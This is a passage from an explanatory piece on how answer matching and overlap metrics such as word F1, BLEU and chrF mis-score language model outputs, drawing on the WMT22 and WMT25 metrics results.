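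Matching worked well on GSM8K, where the answer is a number that the program could usually find. On other tasks, it sometimes failed because the model ignored the format and the program found no answer to compare. Llama 3 70B did this on more than 60% of mathematics problems, which accounted for 29 of the 30 percentage points it lost in measured accuracy. As a result, it dropped 13 places among the 36 models.

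In other cases the model followed the format but wrote too much. Suppose the reference has m words and the extracted answer has n words, including all m in the right order. Then

$$F = \frac{2m}{m+n}$$

Word-overlap F1 falls below 0.5 when the answer is more than three times as long as the reference. With a cutoff of 0.5, which was apparently used here, "in Paris" passes against the reference "Paris" with a score of 0.67, but "it is in Paris" fails with 0.4. Gemma 3 27B followed the format almost perfectly on questions about a passage but still lost 29 points because its answers did not match the references closely enough.

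Nearly all the distortions made models look worse than they were. Extracted text that matches a short reference is usually right, but text that doesn't match may also be right. Matching therefore rewards short, tidy output, which changes the ranking of the models. Qwen 3 32B fell almost 18 places on multiple-choice questions, mainly because its answers failed to match even after the program had extracted them.

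### Translation, where BLEU began

Translation should be one of the tasks where overlap scores work best, because the source sentence determines the content, and they did work well for it in 2002. But the 2022 report on the annual comparison of translation metrics at WMT, a machine translation conference, had "Stop Using BLEU" in its title, referring to a widely used n-gram overlap score.

*Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) compared metrics on translations from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English. Professional translators and trained annotators marked the errors in each translation, with 5 penalty points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. BLEU came last of the 13 metrics that use a reference. BERTScore and chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters instead of words, also finished in the lower half. The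 best of the 13 were neural networks trained on human ratings of translations.

The source text still constrained translations as much as it had in 2002, but the systems had become much better. In English to German, the best system averaged 0.79 penalty points per segment, better than the 0.91 of one of the two human references. Most of the other systems averaged between 1.0 and 1.8. The ceiling that a reference puts on an overlap score had therefore become a problem in translation too.

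When systems are this close, the same metric shows a lower correlation. Suppose that a score equals quality plus unrelated noise, that quality varies with standard deviation σ_q, and that the noise has standard deviation σ_e. Then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

If the law solutions had varied half as much in quality and the noise had stayed the same, BLEU's correlation of 0.70 would have fallen to 0.44.

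One of the WMT results is more favorable to BLEU. Freitag and colleagues sampled 256 translations of each sentence from one model and used a metric to choose the one most similar to the rest. Into German, the translations chosen with BLEU averaged 0.96 penalty points, fewer than those chosen with two trained metrics (1.08 and 1.11). Into Russian, BLEU also beat the one trained metric listed, but from Chinese into English it did worse than both trained metrics. In this test, BLEU measured agreement among many attempts instead of similarity to one person's wording.

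The 2025 results complicated the advice to abandon overlap. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covered 16 language pairs, 14 of them with references. Raters based on large language models were best at ranking whole systems, but chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, another embedding score, made up the top three groups at ranking different translations of the same passage. All three beat trained metrics that had led in recent years. The organizers called this surprising and said it needed further analysis.

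The choice of passages may have helped chrF. To bring out differences between systems, the organizers had people rate only the half of the passages whose translations differed most from one another, as measured by chrF. This selection gives overlap scores larger differences to detect. The test also included languages such as Bhojpuri, for which trained metrics have probably seen few human ratings, while chrF needs none. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and chrF's success does not show that BLEU is reliable.

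Across these tasks, overlap scores track quality best when only a few answers are acceptable in content, when that content has fixed terms, and when the systems differ widely. The law cases met all three conditions. Translation in 2022 met the first and partly met the second, but most of the systems were too similar for BLEU to separate them reliably.
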